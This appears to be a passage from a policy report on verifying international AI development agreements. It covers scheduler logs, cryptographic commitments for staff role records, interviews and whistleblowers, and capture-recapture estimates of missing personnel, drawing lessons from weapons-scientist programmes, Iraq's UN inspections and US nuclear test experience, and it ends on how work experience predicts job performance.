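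A verifier should look at chip time first. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a language-model project that had 800 H100s to itself. Most of its jobs were small, but a few large ones took most of the chip time. Counting jobs would therefore pick out people who ran many small tests. Even large jobs need careful interpretation, because one run can appear as dozens of jobs. For example, each of the 35 or more manual restarts of OPT-175B could have created a new job, submitted by whoever was on duty.

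The log also does not show what a job was for. *OmniPilot* (2026) collected 500,000 Slurm job records and could identify only 903 that looked like uses of vLLM, a program for running language models. The database covered every user but did not record which model a job ran. Job scripts, the instructions users submit with their jobs, might have shown this, but the researchers chose not to search them, to protect privacy.

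How long job records survive depends on the operator's settings. Slurm's manual, in a version hosted by Debian, describes an option that deletes job records once they reach an age the operator picks, which can be months or hours. According to SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, the software does not archive deleted job records unless the operator turns archiving on. *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (Nielsen, 2025), a support request from a Danish university, describes a policy of never deleting job information. The support reply it quotes suggests a shorter limit for sites that store job scripts, because the scripts take up so much space. Job scripts, the most informative part of the record, may therefore be deleted first unless a treaty sets a minimum retention period.

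Inspectors can check a scheduler log against power use. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) used both kinds of data from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 chips. After the timestamps were corrected, the number of chips with power readings equalled the number the scheduler had allocated in the median minute, and was at least 86% of that number in nine minutes out of ten. The two records can therefore differ a little even when nobody has altered them. But a company that deleted a two-month job from its log would leave a lot of electricity use unexplained. Power readings would not reveal whether the company had changed only the name of the person who submitted the job.

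### Fixing the records in advance

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists doctored logs among the ways to evade a data centre inspection. A treaty could make logs harder to doctor by requiring companies to lock their records during a run, before anyone knows which entries will matter.

The method uses a *hash*, a short code that a known algorithm computes from a message. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, only the original message leads to that hash, and nobody can reconstruct the message from it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a scheme that would let North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations but reveal them one at a time. *Cryptographic Data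 Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the same idea to sealed warhead declarations that a state opens only when challenged. An AI company could use it for roles:

1. For each person on the run, the company writes an entry with their identity, role, dates and the hashes of supporting documents. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess an entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.
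2. It also adds a random number that the verifier has just issued, which proves that the company did not prepare the commitment earlier.
3. The company hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. The company gives the verifier the final hash, and the verifier records the date. The names stay with the company.
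5. When the verifier later asks about one entry, the company reveals it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The verifier recalculates the final hash and checks that it matches.

For 1,024 people, the company would reveal one entry and ten hashes, and the verifier would learn nothing about the other 1,023. An entry can also have layers. In the North Korean example, the first layer gives a site's type, location and status. The second, which the state can release later, gives the number of warheads. A company could reveal the engineer's role and dates first, and her meeting notes only if a dispute remained.

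The scheme proves that an entry has not changed since the date of the commitment, but not that it was true to begin with. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that the sealed contents could be a lie that nobody detects for a long time, and recommends opening some of them at random or in response to specific suspicions. If 10 of 200 entries are false and the verifier opens 20 at random, it has about a 66% chance of opening at least one false entry, though it still needs other evidence to recognise that the entry is false.

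The verifier should also accept only one commitment per run and period. Otherwise, a company could file two versions, one with the real leads and one without, and decide later which to open. A company could do something similar if the hash algorithm were weak. Researchers have already made two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues propose combining several algorithms, so that each government can choose one it trusts. The combination resists such forgery as long as at least one of the algorithms does.

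Leaving someone out is harder to detect than changing an entry. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and include an entry for every point, even though they expect only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspects a place, North Korea has to show whether it declared a site there. A company could similarly include an entry for every employee number, with most marked "no role". But the verifier would have to suspect the right person first, and someone on another organisation's payroll would have no employee number to check.

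### Asking the people who were there

Colleagues know things that nobody wrote down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular, private interviews in which employees might reveal violations by accident, and whistleblower programmes for those who want to report them. The interviews could also help to establish who led a run.

Wasil and colleagues favour semi-structured interviews, in which an interviewer asks everyone the same core questions and then follows up on the answers. It would be better to ask who could have stopped the run, whom the interviewee contacted when the loss rose, and whose objections changed the data than to ask who led the run, because people understand leadership differently. The verifier should choose the interviewees, perhaps from the rota and code history, and speak to them separately before they can compare answers.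 If 11 of 14 colleagues independently describe the same engineer as the person who decided on restarts, the state will find it hard to maintain that she only helped. Somebody may have coached the colleagues if all 14 use the same phrases to describe her as junior.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether people have the knowledge their stated role requires. An interviewer could ask a declared lead why the team restarted on a certain date and compare the answer with the incident notes. This could expose an impostor the state sent in place of the real lead. It works less well against a real lead who pretends to know little. Polygraphs would not solve that problem because, as Scher notes, the scientific community has not established that they are reliable for screening.

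Employees also need protection from their employers. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the company would send relevant staff to a building the verifier had secured, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. The employee could read the company's declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see. The verifier would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the company had made the same claims elsewhere. Both sides would agree in advance on what the verifier could ask, because a conversation about a training run can easily reveal trade secrets.

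Money and legal protection may help too. Scher points to a US programme that pays people who report securities violations 10–30% of the penalties collected, and Scher and colleagues note that the EU AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Rewards can also attract false accusations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when other evidence confirms the report, which seems especially important if the accusation is that a colleague secretly led a run.

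**Signed attestations.** Scher also suggests requiring five or more employees from different divisions to declare periodically that their organisation is doing no prohibited research. A treaty could ask a similar group to sign the list of people who led training runs. The model is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements.

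Five signatures are much stronger evidence if the signers decide independently. If each had a 20% chance of refusing to sign a false list, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If the company picked five loyal managers, that chance might be close to zero. Scher considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would be more useful against a careless company, or one whose government was not helping it cheat.

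### Estimating how many names are missing

Suppose a verifier has two lists of people who worked on a run. One names 120 people, the other names 90, and 60 people appear on both. Together, the lists name 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 people. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many people are on neither list. The first list includes 60 of the 90 people on the second, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of the whole team, then:

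estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

About 30 people are therefore missing. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 160 to 200, so about 10 to 50 people could be missing.

The calculation assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. A secret group breaks this assumption. If the team really had 240 people and the company kept 60 of them off both lists, the other 180 could produce the same figures. The verifier would look for 30 missing people when 90 were missing.

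The estimate can be too low even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a team has 100 well-known researchers, each with a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and 100 little-known engineers, each with a 20% chance. Each list would have about 110 names, and about 85 would appear on both, nearly all of them well-known researchers. The estimated total would be 110 × 110 ÷ 85, or about 142, for a team of 200. The lists overlap heavily because both favour the same people, which makes them look more complete than they are.

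Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the verifier failed to match 10 of the 60 shared names because they were spelled differently, the estimated total would rise to 216 and the estimated number missing to 56. The estimate would also rise if the two lists covered different specialities.

A third source can expose some of these errors. Suppose interviews produce 40 names. If the estimate of 180 is right and the interviews are independent of the lists, about 33 of the 40 should already be among the 150 known people. If only 24 are, the lists probably include about 60% of the team, which would put the total nearer 250. Payroll and a published contributor list are a poor pair because both come from the employer. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and a list from either effort would depend less on what the company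 chose to disclose.

The method is also unreliable for small groups such as run leads. If one source lists eight leads, another lists six, and four names appear in both, the method estimates that two leads are missing from both sources. If five names appear in both, the estimate falls below one. A verifier could reasonably use such an estimate to decide whether to keep looking, but not as grounds for accusing anyone.

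### Whether a list of people can ever be complete

Harack and colleagues doubt that a state could prove its list complete even if it wanted to. A state can give a credible account of what a declared team did, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. UN inspectors faced the same difficulty with Iraq's declared lists of weapons scientists. A state could also hide prohibited work from the people available for interview, give that work only to loyal staff, or threaten employees' families. Wasil and colleagues note that an organisation not registered as an AI developer could also do the prohibited work.

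Harack and colleagues think a full count of advanced AI chips would be much easier than a full count of engineers. If a state accounts for 95% of its computing power, a secret project can use at most the other 5%, unless the state also has chips that nobody has counted. But an unaccounted-for 5% of its engineers might include everyone the project needs.

Detailed staff data is also sensitive. Harack and colleagues warn that even the home or work addresses of important people could matter to national security, and that a system with full access to these people's activities would be a valuable target for spies. They assume that whistleblower schemes can work in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

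Baker and colleagues give personnel checks more weight. Of their six largely independent layers of verification, three monitor chips and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The human layers can also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to defeat chip monitoring might need people to tamper with hardware or plant flaws in chip designs, and any of them could reveal it. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well the human layers would work against a small, loyal group, and that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs.

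An imperfect extra check can be worth having, as Harack and colleagues' arithmetic shows. If a state has a 5% chance of evading one check and a 20% chance of evading another, and the two are independent, its chance of evading both is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If whatever defeats the first check also defeats the second, the chance stays at 5%, so the second check adds nothing. A secret project staffed entirely by trusted military engineers might come close to this second case, because the same people could falsify the chip records and lie in the interviews. A commercial laboratory with hundreds of staff, many of whom might later work abroad, would find it harder to defeat both checks.

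The objection is therefore strongest against using a staff list to prove that no secret project exists. It is weaker against checking what a declared person did, which requires records about someone the verifier can already name. The worry about sensitive data applies to both, but a treaty can limit how much the verifier collects. Monitoring researchers' whereabouts, as in the online version of Article IX, is close to what Harack and colleagues warn about. Sealed role records need not include home addresses, and the company would open them one at a time. Governments would probably still resist opening them for staff on classified projects, whose records the verifier would most want to see.

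## How weapons-scientist programmes tested claimed experience

Governments have had to judge people's weapons experience before, often without access to their personnel files. From 1994, the US Department of Energy paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, so it had to decide who had been a weapons scientist. In 2002, UN inspectors told Iraq to name the people behind its banned weapons programmes. The American weapons laboratories had full access to their own files, but they had no explosive nuclear tests after 1992, so younger staff could no longer gain the experience that had marked out a proven designer.

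### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay, and Western governments feared they would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States and other governments funded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite ISTC as a precedent for Article IX. The US Energy Department's programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, sent its payments through ISTC, a similar centre in Ukraine, or an American foundation.

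GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a review of the Energy Department's programme by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how officials classified the people it paid. The department had three categories:

- Category I: direct experience in the research, development, design, production or testing of weapons of mass destruction
- Category II: indirect experience, in underlying technologies that such weapons could use
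- Category III: no relevant experience

The department's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991. Congress had also barred the department from supplementing the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked directly on such weapons or their missiles. The law seems stricter than the guidance, which allowed up to 40% of a project's participants to have no weapons background, though some of them may have been support staff.

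The organisations that made the payments used more specific codes. ISTC had 23, including one for detonators and another for equipment for producing heavy water. The codes recorded what a person had worked on, but not for how long or at what level. A warhead's chief designer and a junior colleague could both truthfully choose the code for "basic knowledge" of nuclear weapons design.

Scientists chose their own codes. The director of their institute, and then the government ministry that oversaw it, certified the choice. Both knew far more about the scientists than any American official did, but they were also on the side receiving the money.

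The Energy Department told GAO that it put each project through eight to ten stages of review. At several stages, nobody could check the scientists' backgrounds. Senior representatives of five American national laboratories said they lacked the time or means to do it and thought it was mainly the department's job. The department usually checked only the key scientists and a few of the people working with them. ISTC relied on the institutes' certificates, and its officials said that the Russian government refused to supply résumés. Three laboratory officials said that Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds. The Ukrainian centre did more than the others, interviewing a sample of participants each year.

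A project's staff could also change after the review. One project to discover new biologically active compounds listed 27 people in its proposal but eventually paid 152, and GAO found no evidence in the project's files that the department had reviewed the newcomers. On a Ukrainian boiler project, only 5 of the 24 people who were paid had been on the list the department approved.

### What the auditors found

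GAO selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects. It excluded those that had not yet paid anyone, were inactive or lacked reliable records, which left 97 projects with 6,453 paid participants. Of these, 3,472 (54%) claimed no weapons experience, and they received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. Fifty-eight of the 97 projects missed the 60% minimum. At least 972 participants were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed, so they were unlikely to have contributed to its weapons.

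The department disputed the conclusion. It replied that US agencies gave limited weight to institute staff's answers to direct questions about weapons work, and that payment data for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience. GAO could not check this and doubted that the department could have analysed every payment record in the time it took to comment on the draft. However, GAO had not chosen its projects at random, so the 54% may not hold for the whole programme, although the 97 projects included 38% of all the people the department said it had supported.

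As the department argued, someone who did not claim weapons experience might still have had it. The Ukrainian centre had a code for people who had never been weapons scientists, but ISTC and the American foundation did not. At those two, a form without a code could mean that the person had no such experience or preferred not to mention it. GAO found that 90% of one project's participants lacked weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory overseeing the project insisted that the participants were under instruction not to discuss it, but GAO found from the payment records that nothing had prevented the project's leader and other scientists from declaring their backgrounds.

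The department agreed to document its reviews better, but said it would keep using the informed judgement of its laboratory experts. Such judgement can also be wrong, as when an official at one American laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the Russian institute in July 2007, the project's leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever done biological weapons research, and the department cancelled the project that month.

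The programme was meant for people with weapons experience, but many participants did not claim any, possibly because they could be paid either way. GAO's totals imply an average of about $5,000 for each person who claimed weapons experience and $2,900 for each person who did not, but the gap may reflect seniority or hours worked. The institutes had more to gain than the individuals. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was contrary to the programme's original purpose.

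American officials disagreed about whether younger scientists should count. A representative of Argonne National Laboratory thought it right to question whether anyone born in the mid-1960s or later should. One at Los Alamos wanted to include people born in 1980 or later, and senior officials at Livermore would have included scientists of any age, because older colleagues can pass on weapons expertise. If Livermore's officials were right, a rule based on a person's own past work would miss some scientists the programmes should have included.

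The programme also had no rule for when a scientist or institute should leave it. The State Department, which funded ISTC, did have a way of ending support, but it considered matters such as whether an institute could pay its salaries regularly. That is a sensible test of need, but it doesn't show whether people still know how to build a weapon. The Energy Department also based its targets on an outdated 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts who posed a risk, even after acknowledging in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000.

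### Iraq's lists of weapons personnel

The UN inspectors in Iraq had stronger legal powers but a less willing partner. A UN commission called UNSCOM inspected the country's weapons programmes from 1991 to 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441, which entitled it to the names of everyone currently or formerly associated with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons.

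Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, explained the request to the Council in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 2002). Iraq could start with the programmes' leaders and work down through managers, scientists and engineers to technicians, leaving out only the basic layer of workers. The request required no decision-making experience and no minimum length of service. Blix wanted to interview some of these people and find out where others now worked. He later added that evidence of former weapons staff having moved to permitted work would give some support to Iraq's assertion that the programmes had ended.

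Iraq answered before the end of December with a list of more than 500 names, including people from the nuclear programme, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2002). In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (Blix, 2003), Blix reported 117 names for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles, or 393 in total. He called the response inadequate. It did not even include everyone Iraq had named in its earlier declarations.

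UNMOVIC could judge Iraq's list of names because it had other records. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) describes a database of about a million entries, drawn from Iraq's declarations, foreign suppliers, intelligence and other sources. On 27 January, *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) compared Iraq's roughly 400 names with more than 3,500 people whom UNSCOM had interviewed or knew about from documents and other sources. Iraq had by then added about 80 names, but its total was still less than a seventh of UNSCOM's.

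That comparison does not show that Iraq was hiding 3,000 weapons scientists. The 3,500 may have included ordinary workers, whom Blix had told Iraq to leave out, and people who had since died or emigrated. Blix also did not tell the Council how many people appeared on both lists, so nobody could use the overlap to estimate how many were on neither. The gaps between Iraq's list and its own declarations are better evidence, because Iraq had already acknowledged that the omitted people took part.

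UN News' *In Iraq, UN continues supervising destruction of missiles* reports a more precise comparison that UNMOVIC made in March. Iraq had listed fewer than 132 experts, specialists and technicians for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's databases listed more than 325 people who had done research related to chemical weapons or held responsible positions in producing them at the Muthanna State Establishment alone. Iraq then supplied another 183 names, but even if none repeated an earlier entry, its total for the whole country would still have been below 315.

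Iraq also began to name people who had taken part in destroying its weapons in 1991. It maintained that it had no more documents about the destruction, so witnesses were especially important. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, reported that by 11 March Iraq was willing to provide more names "in particular areas on request". This suggests that a list can become more complete under pressure, particularly if inspectors can point to specific gaps.

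However, knowing someone's name was of limited use if that person would not speak freely. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that, by the end of February, inspectors had asked 28 people for interviews in Baghdad without Iraqi observers. At first, all of them refused. Blix suggested that people who insisted on having an official present might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked.

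The inspectors had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested by the time they left on 18 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq had supplied 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed banned weapons materials. The inspectors left before they could interview the listed experts who had helped to destroy anthrax.

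UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. Many items remained unaccounted for, but *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003) reports that Blix warned in June against concluding that something exists just because it is unaccounted for. US-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. The personnel lists were incomplete, as UNMOVIC had said, but the missing names were not a sign of a large hidden arsenal. If a state's declaration under an AI agreement omitted three people who had led training runs, the verifier would have good reason to interview them, but could not infer from the omission that they were working on a secret project.

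### American designers after the last nuclear test

On 23 September 1992, the United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test before its moratorium. Until then, weapon designers could check their predictions about a device by exploding it. Those who had done this at least once had *test experience*, which the laboratories treated as an important credential.

Test experience is easier to count than most kinds, because each test had a date and a laboratory responsible for the device. But someone still has to decide which roles qualify. The physicist who designed the device, the engineer who assembled it and the specialist who measured the explosion all worked on the test, but only the physicist saw their own design succeed or fail. Counting all three would make a laboratory's design ability look much stronger than counting only the designers.

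Whichever roles qualified, the number had to fall, because people retired and nobody could replace them without another test. If a laboratory started with *N* people who had test experience and lost a share *r* of them each year, then after *t* years:

people remaining = *N* × (1 − *r*)^*t*

If a group of 100 people with test experience in 1992 shrank by 7% a year, about 48 would remain after ten years, 23 after twenty and eight by 2026. These figures are illustrative, but the youngest people with test experience are certainly nearing retirement, since someone who was 25 at the last test would now be 59.

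The laboratories trained new designers in other ways. Los Alamos set up a formal course, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, and experienced designers, while still available, taught newcomers. New designers could also practise by simulating a previously tested device on a computer and comparing the result with measurements from the original test. Subcritical experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, show how the material behaves but not how a whole weapon would perform.

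Certification of the weapons continued too. Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires a new test. One method they use compares a weapon's margin with the uncertainty in the calculation:

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

Suppose a weapon's first stage must release at least 10 units of energy to set off the second. If a simulation predicts 14 units, the margin is 4. If the uncertainty is 2 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, which is reassuring, but if the uncertainty is 5, the ratio is 0.8 and the weapon might fail. The calculation still depends on people choosing the right simulation and judging its uncertainty honestly, so Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work.

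These methods certify weapons rather than people. They cannot establish that a designer trained since 1992 is as good as one who had worked on several tests, because the most direct comparison would require more tests. But the younger designers are clearly not novices. If a foreign government monitored only those American nuclear weapon designers who had test experience, it would now be watching a few people near retirement and missing nearly everyone who does the work.

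A long halt in frontier AI training could likewise make a list of run leads incomplete. Researchers could practise on permitted runs and study the records of old ones, as the younger weapon designers did. After ten years, some of them might be able to lead a large run although none had ever done so. The verifier would need a second criterion for the list, perhaps advanced training or current responsibilities.

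### How the incentives differed

The Soviet-era institutes had a reason to claim experience for their staff because it could attract aid money, while Iraq, which faced inspection, had a reason to leave people out. The American laboratories had neither motive when they counted people with test experience, but they did have some interest in the result, since a shrinking number would strengthen their case for better simulators and more training.

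The Energy Department also had an interest in high numbers. It claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians, but that total included people with no weapons experience. A treaty body that reported its success as the number of researchers monitored might be tempted to define researchers just as broadly, so a separate body should audit its figures.

Covered persons under an AI agreement would mostly face the same incentives as in Iraq, but a treaty could weaken those incentives by paying people whose work it had ended. Suppose a state declares 40 run leads, but 70 people apply for payments as former leads. Some of the extra 30 may be exaggerating, while others may be people the state should have declared. The verifier can check those 30 names against employers' records, which is much easier than looking for unknown people. The method would not find engineers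 whose government had told them not to apply, probably including the staff of any secret project.

Payments would also need better application forms than the ones ISTC used. Applicants who had no relevant experience, or who were not free to answer, should have to state this, so that a blank is not taken to mean either. The payment could depend on the job the person had lost rather than on how impressive they made it sound.

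### What carries over to AI

Several conditions that helped governments to classify weapons scientists are weaker or absent in AI.

| Condition | Weapons programmes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Usually a known state institute, sometimes for a whole career | Competing companies, sometimes in different countries |
| Types of work | Tasks such as making detonators stayed recognisable for decades | Important roles can change within a few years |
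| Qualifying work | A full nuclear test is hard to hide | A training run can resemble other computing |
| Public information | Little, because the work was secret | Papers, contributor lists and career histories |
| Independent records | UNSCOM collected them in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 | No treaty verifier has begun to collect them |

Weapons scientists' experience was easier to verify mainly because they worked at closed institutes. According to GAO, the institute in Sarov, where Soviet scientists designed and assembled their first nuclear bomb, employed about 24,000 people. A verifier who knew that someone had worked in the design division of such an institute knew a good deal about them, and a single director could certify most of their career. A frontier AI researcher, by contrast, may have worked for three companies in five years. The current employer can certify only the latest job,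 so the verifier would need records from the other two companies, one of which might be in a country that had not signed the treaty.

Stable job categories made the ISTC codes possible. An AI treaty could have codes for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software that spreads a training run across many chips, but these would need frequent review. The codes should also show level of responsibility and duration, which the ISTC codes omitted. Otherwise, a person who had directed reinforcement learning for two years would have the same code as someone who had helped with it for a month.

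Like the weapons-scientist programmes, an AI verifier would rely on self-reporting and would struggle to check it when a government refuses to release files. It would also benefit from records that the declaring state does not control. UNMOVIC could challenge Iraq's lists because UNSCOM had spent years interviewing people and collecting documents. A new AI verifier would start with almost no records of its own, but it could at least save contributor lists and public career histories before the agreement takes effect.

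## How well experience predicts performance

The weapons programmes struggled to establish what people had done. An experience threshold also assumes that someone who has done a job once is better at doing it again, and even perfect records would not show whether that is true. Employers tend to make the same assumption. According to an article by four management researchers on the LSE business blog, one analysis of online job advertisements found that over 80% required or preferred experience. Psychologists have tested the assumption in many ordinary jobs, and their results depend heavily on how they measure experience.

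### Correlation and validity

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If experience and performance had a correlation of 1, ranking people by experience would also rank them by performance. At 0, experience would not help predict performance, and below 0, more experienced people would tend to perform worse. Psychologists call the correlation between a hiring criterion and later performance the criterion's *validity*.

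Most correlations between experience and performance are well below 0.5, so selecting people by experience leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose a verifier wants to find the 500 most capable people among 5,000 technical staff and selects the 500 most experienced. Choosing at random would find about 50 of the most capable. If both experience and capability follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 would raise that to about 61, a correlation of 0.27 to about 101, and a correlation of 0.43 to about 142. Even at 0.43, the other 358 people selected would not be among the 500 most capable.

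### What the main reviews found

The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies and give more weight to the larger ones. *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001) analysed 44 correlations from 22 studies with a total sample of 25,911. The jobs ranged from garment work and vehicle repair to management. The average correlation between experience and performance was 0.27, after allowing for errors in measuring performance.

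They then separated three measures of experience. *Amount* is a count, such as how many times an army mechanic had repaired a starter or generator. *Time* is years in a job or organisation. *Type* is the kind of work, such as how closely a manager's last job resembled the present one. The correlation with performance was 0.43 for amount, 0.27 for time and 0.21 for type. Experience of a specific task also correlated more strongly with performance (0.41) than experience of a job (0.27) or an organisation (0.16).

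These results suggest counting the relevant tasks a person has done, not the years they have been employed, but the evidence for counting is thin. Only five of the 44 correlations measured experience as an amount, and only six measured experience of a specific task. Quinones and colleagues found no counts of whole jobs or organisations, so the five must be among the six, and the two highest figures come from nearly the same data. The higher and lower figures also come from different studies of different workers, so something other than the measure of experience could explain part of the gap.

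The correlation between experience and performance also depended on how performance was measured. It was 0.39 for objective results, such as output or a practical test, and 0.24 for ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the workers themselves. One possible reason is that supervisors expect less of newcomers and rate them more generously.

Most of these studies looked at people's experience in their current job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) instead examined whether experience gained before joining an organisation predicted performance there. It considered more than 1,500 studies and used 81 independent samples. Prehire experience had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, based on 44 samples and 11,785 people. The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and zero with whether people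 later left.

The researchers suggest on the LSE blog that having held a job does not show how well someone did it, and that jobs with the same title can differ greatly between organisations. Although they found that earlier experience was a weak predictor of performance overall, it predicted performance better when people had just started a job and when the study measured experience of particular tasks.

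Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, compared experience with other ways of choosing staff, including structured interviews and work sample tests. In a structured interview, every candidate answers planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers consistently. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job.

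| Predictor | Correlation with performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times a person has done the task | 0.43 | Quinones and colleagues |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | Sackett and colleagues |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | Sackett and colleagues |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | Sackett and colleagues |
| Time in the job or organisation | 0.27 | Quinones and colleagues |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | Sackett and colleagues |
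| Relevant experience before hiring | 0.07 | Sackett and colleagues |

The figure of 0.07 is an average across 32 of the samples that Van Iddekinge and colleagues collected. The correlation varies between settings, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that its true value is below −0.07 in about one setting in ten.

### Why the results differ

The main reason is that time in a current job differs from experience before hiring. Someone who has spent five years in a job has learned that employer's tools, habits and people, and some of those who did badly have probably left. Much of this advantage disappears when a person changes employers. An older, widely used estimate of 0.18 for experience came mainly from people already in their jobs, so Sackett and colleagues replaced it with the lower figure for applicants.

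Statistical corrections also affect the numbers. Ratings of performance are inconsistent, which makes any correlation with them look weaker than it is. Researchers correct for this with a simple formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

A perfectly consistent measure has a reliability of 1. For job knowledge tests, the observed correlation was 0.31 and the assumed reliability was 0.60, so the corrected correlation is 0.31 ÷ √0.60, or 0.40.

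*Restricted range* is a more difficult problem. If a company hires only people with at least five years' experience, a study of its staff cannot show how people with none would have done, and the correlation between experience and performance will usually be lower among its staff than among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among its staff falls by 40%. A researcher would have to raise the observed correlation by about two-thirds to correct for this.

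If the employer chose people on some other basis, the spread changes much less, and the right correction is usually below 10%. Many earlier reviews applied the large correction to studies that needed only the small one, and so inflated their results. Restricted range probably doesn't explain the weak result for experience before hiring, because correcting for it would raise the figure only from 0.07 to about 0.08. However, only three of the studies reported the information needed for a proper estimate.

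### What this means for training runs

A secret project would hire people from elsewhere, so the research on experience before hiring seems more relevant. On average, that research gives little support for an experience threshold. But both exceptions apply to a secret project, because it would want people who are useful as soon as they arrive and who have done one particular task. A rule that counted the large runs someone had led, or the serious failures they had dealt with, would fit the better evidence more closely than one that counted years in AI.

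Even so, frontier training differs from most of the jobs in these studies. An army mechanic may repair dozens of starters alone, and an examiner can test each repair. A run lead may direct two or three frontier-scale runs in a career, always with a large team, so a good result could reflect the lead's judgement, a colleague's or the company's supply of chips. There are also too few leads for a reliable study. Restricted range would be severe, because companies rarely let someone with no relevant background direct a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers cannot observe how rejected candidates would have done.

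Experience can also correlate weakly with performance among experienced staff even if having some experience is much better than having none. If people learn most of what they need from their first large run, leads with one run and leads with five may perform about equally well, but both might do far better than a newcomer. A verifier cares most about the difference between no runs and one, which most of the averages above do not isolate.

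A treaty might reasonably prefer experience to structured interviews and job knowledge tests, even though these seem to predict performance better, because people can fail them on purpose. They work in hiring because candidates try to do well, which a lead hoping to avoid monitoring would not. Having led a run is harder to hide, at least where the employer's records survive.

### Flight hours as a legal threshold

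Aviation has relied on measured experience for decades. Pilots record their flying time in logbooks, including their hours as pilot in command, and regulators require minimum totals for some jobs.

A pilot's logged command time can include flights on which someone else was legally in charge. Under US rules, a pilot can log time as pilot in command while they are the only one handling the controls of an aircraft they are qualified to fly. An instructor can also log the same hour as pilot in command. Two people may therefore both record having commanded one flight, much as two co-leads could both claim credit for a training run.

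On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the probable cause was that the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have lowered the nose. The crew had also failed to notice that the aircraft was slowing down, and had chatted about other matters during the approach.

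Congress then required airline first officers, who previously needed only about 250 hours, to hold the same certificate as captains. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put this into effect. The certificate generally requires 1,500 flight hours and a minimum age of 23. Former military pilots can qualify for a restricted version with 750 hours, and aviation graduates with 1,000 or 1,250. Captains also need 1,000 hours in airline or similar operations.

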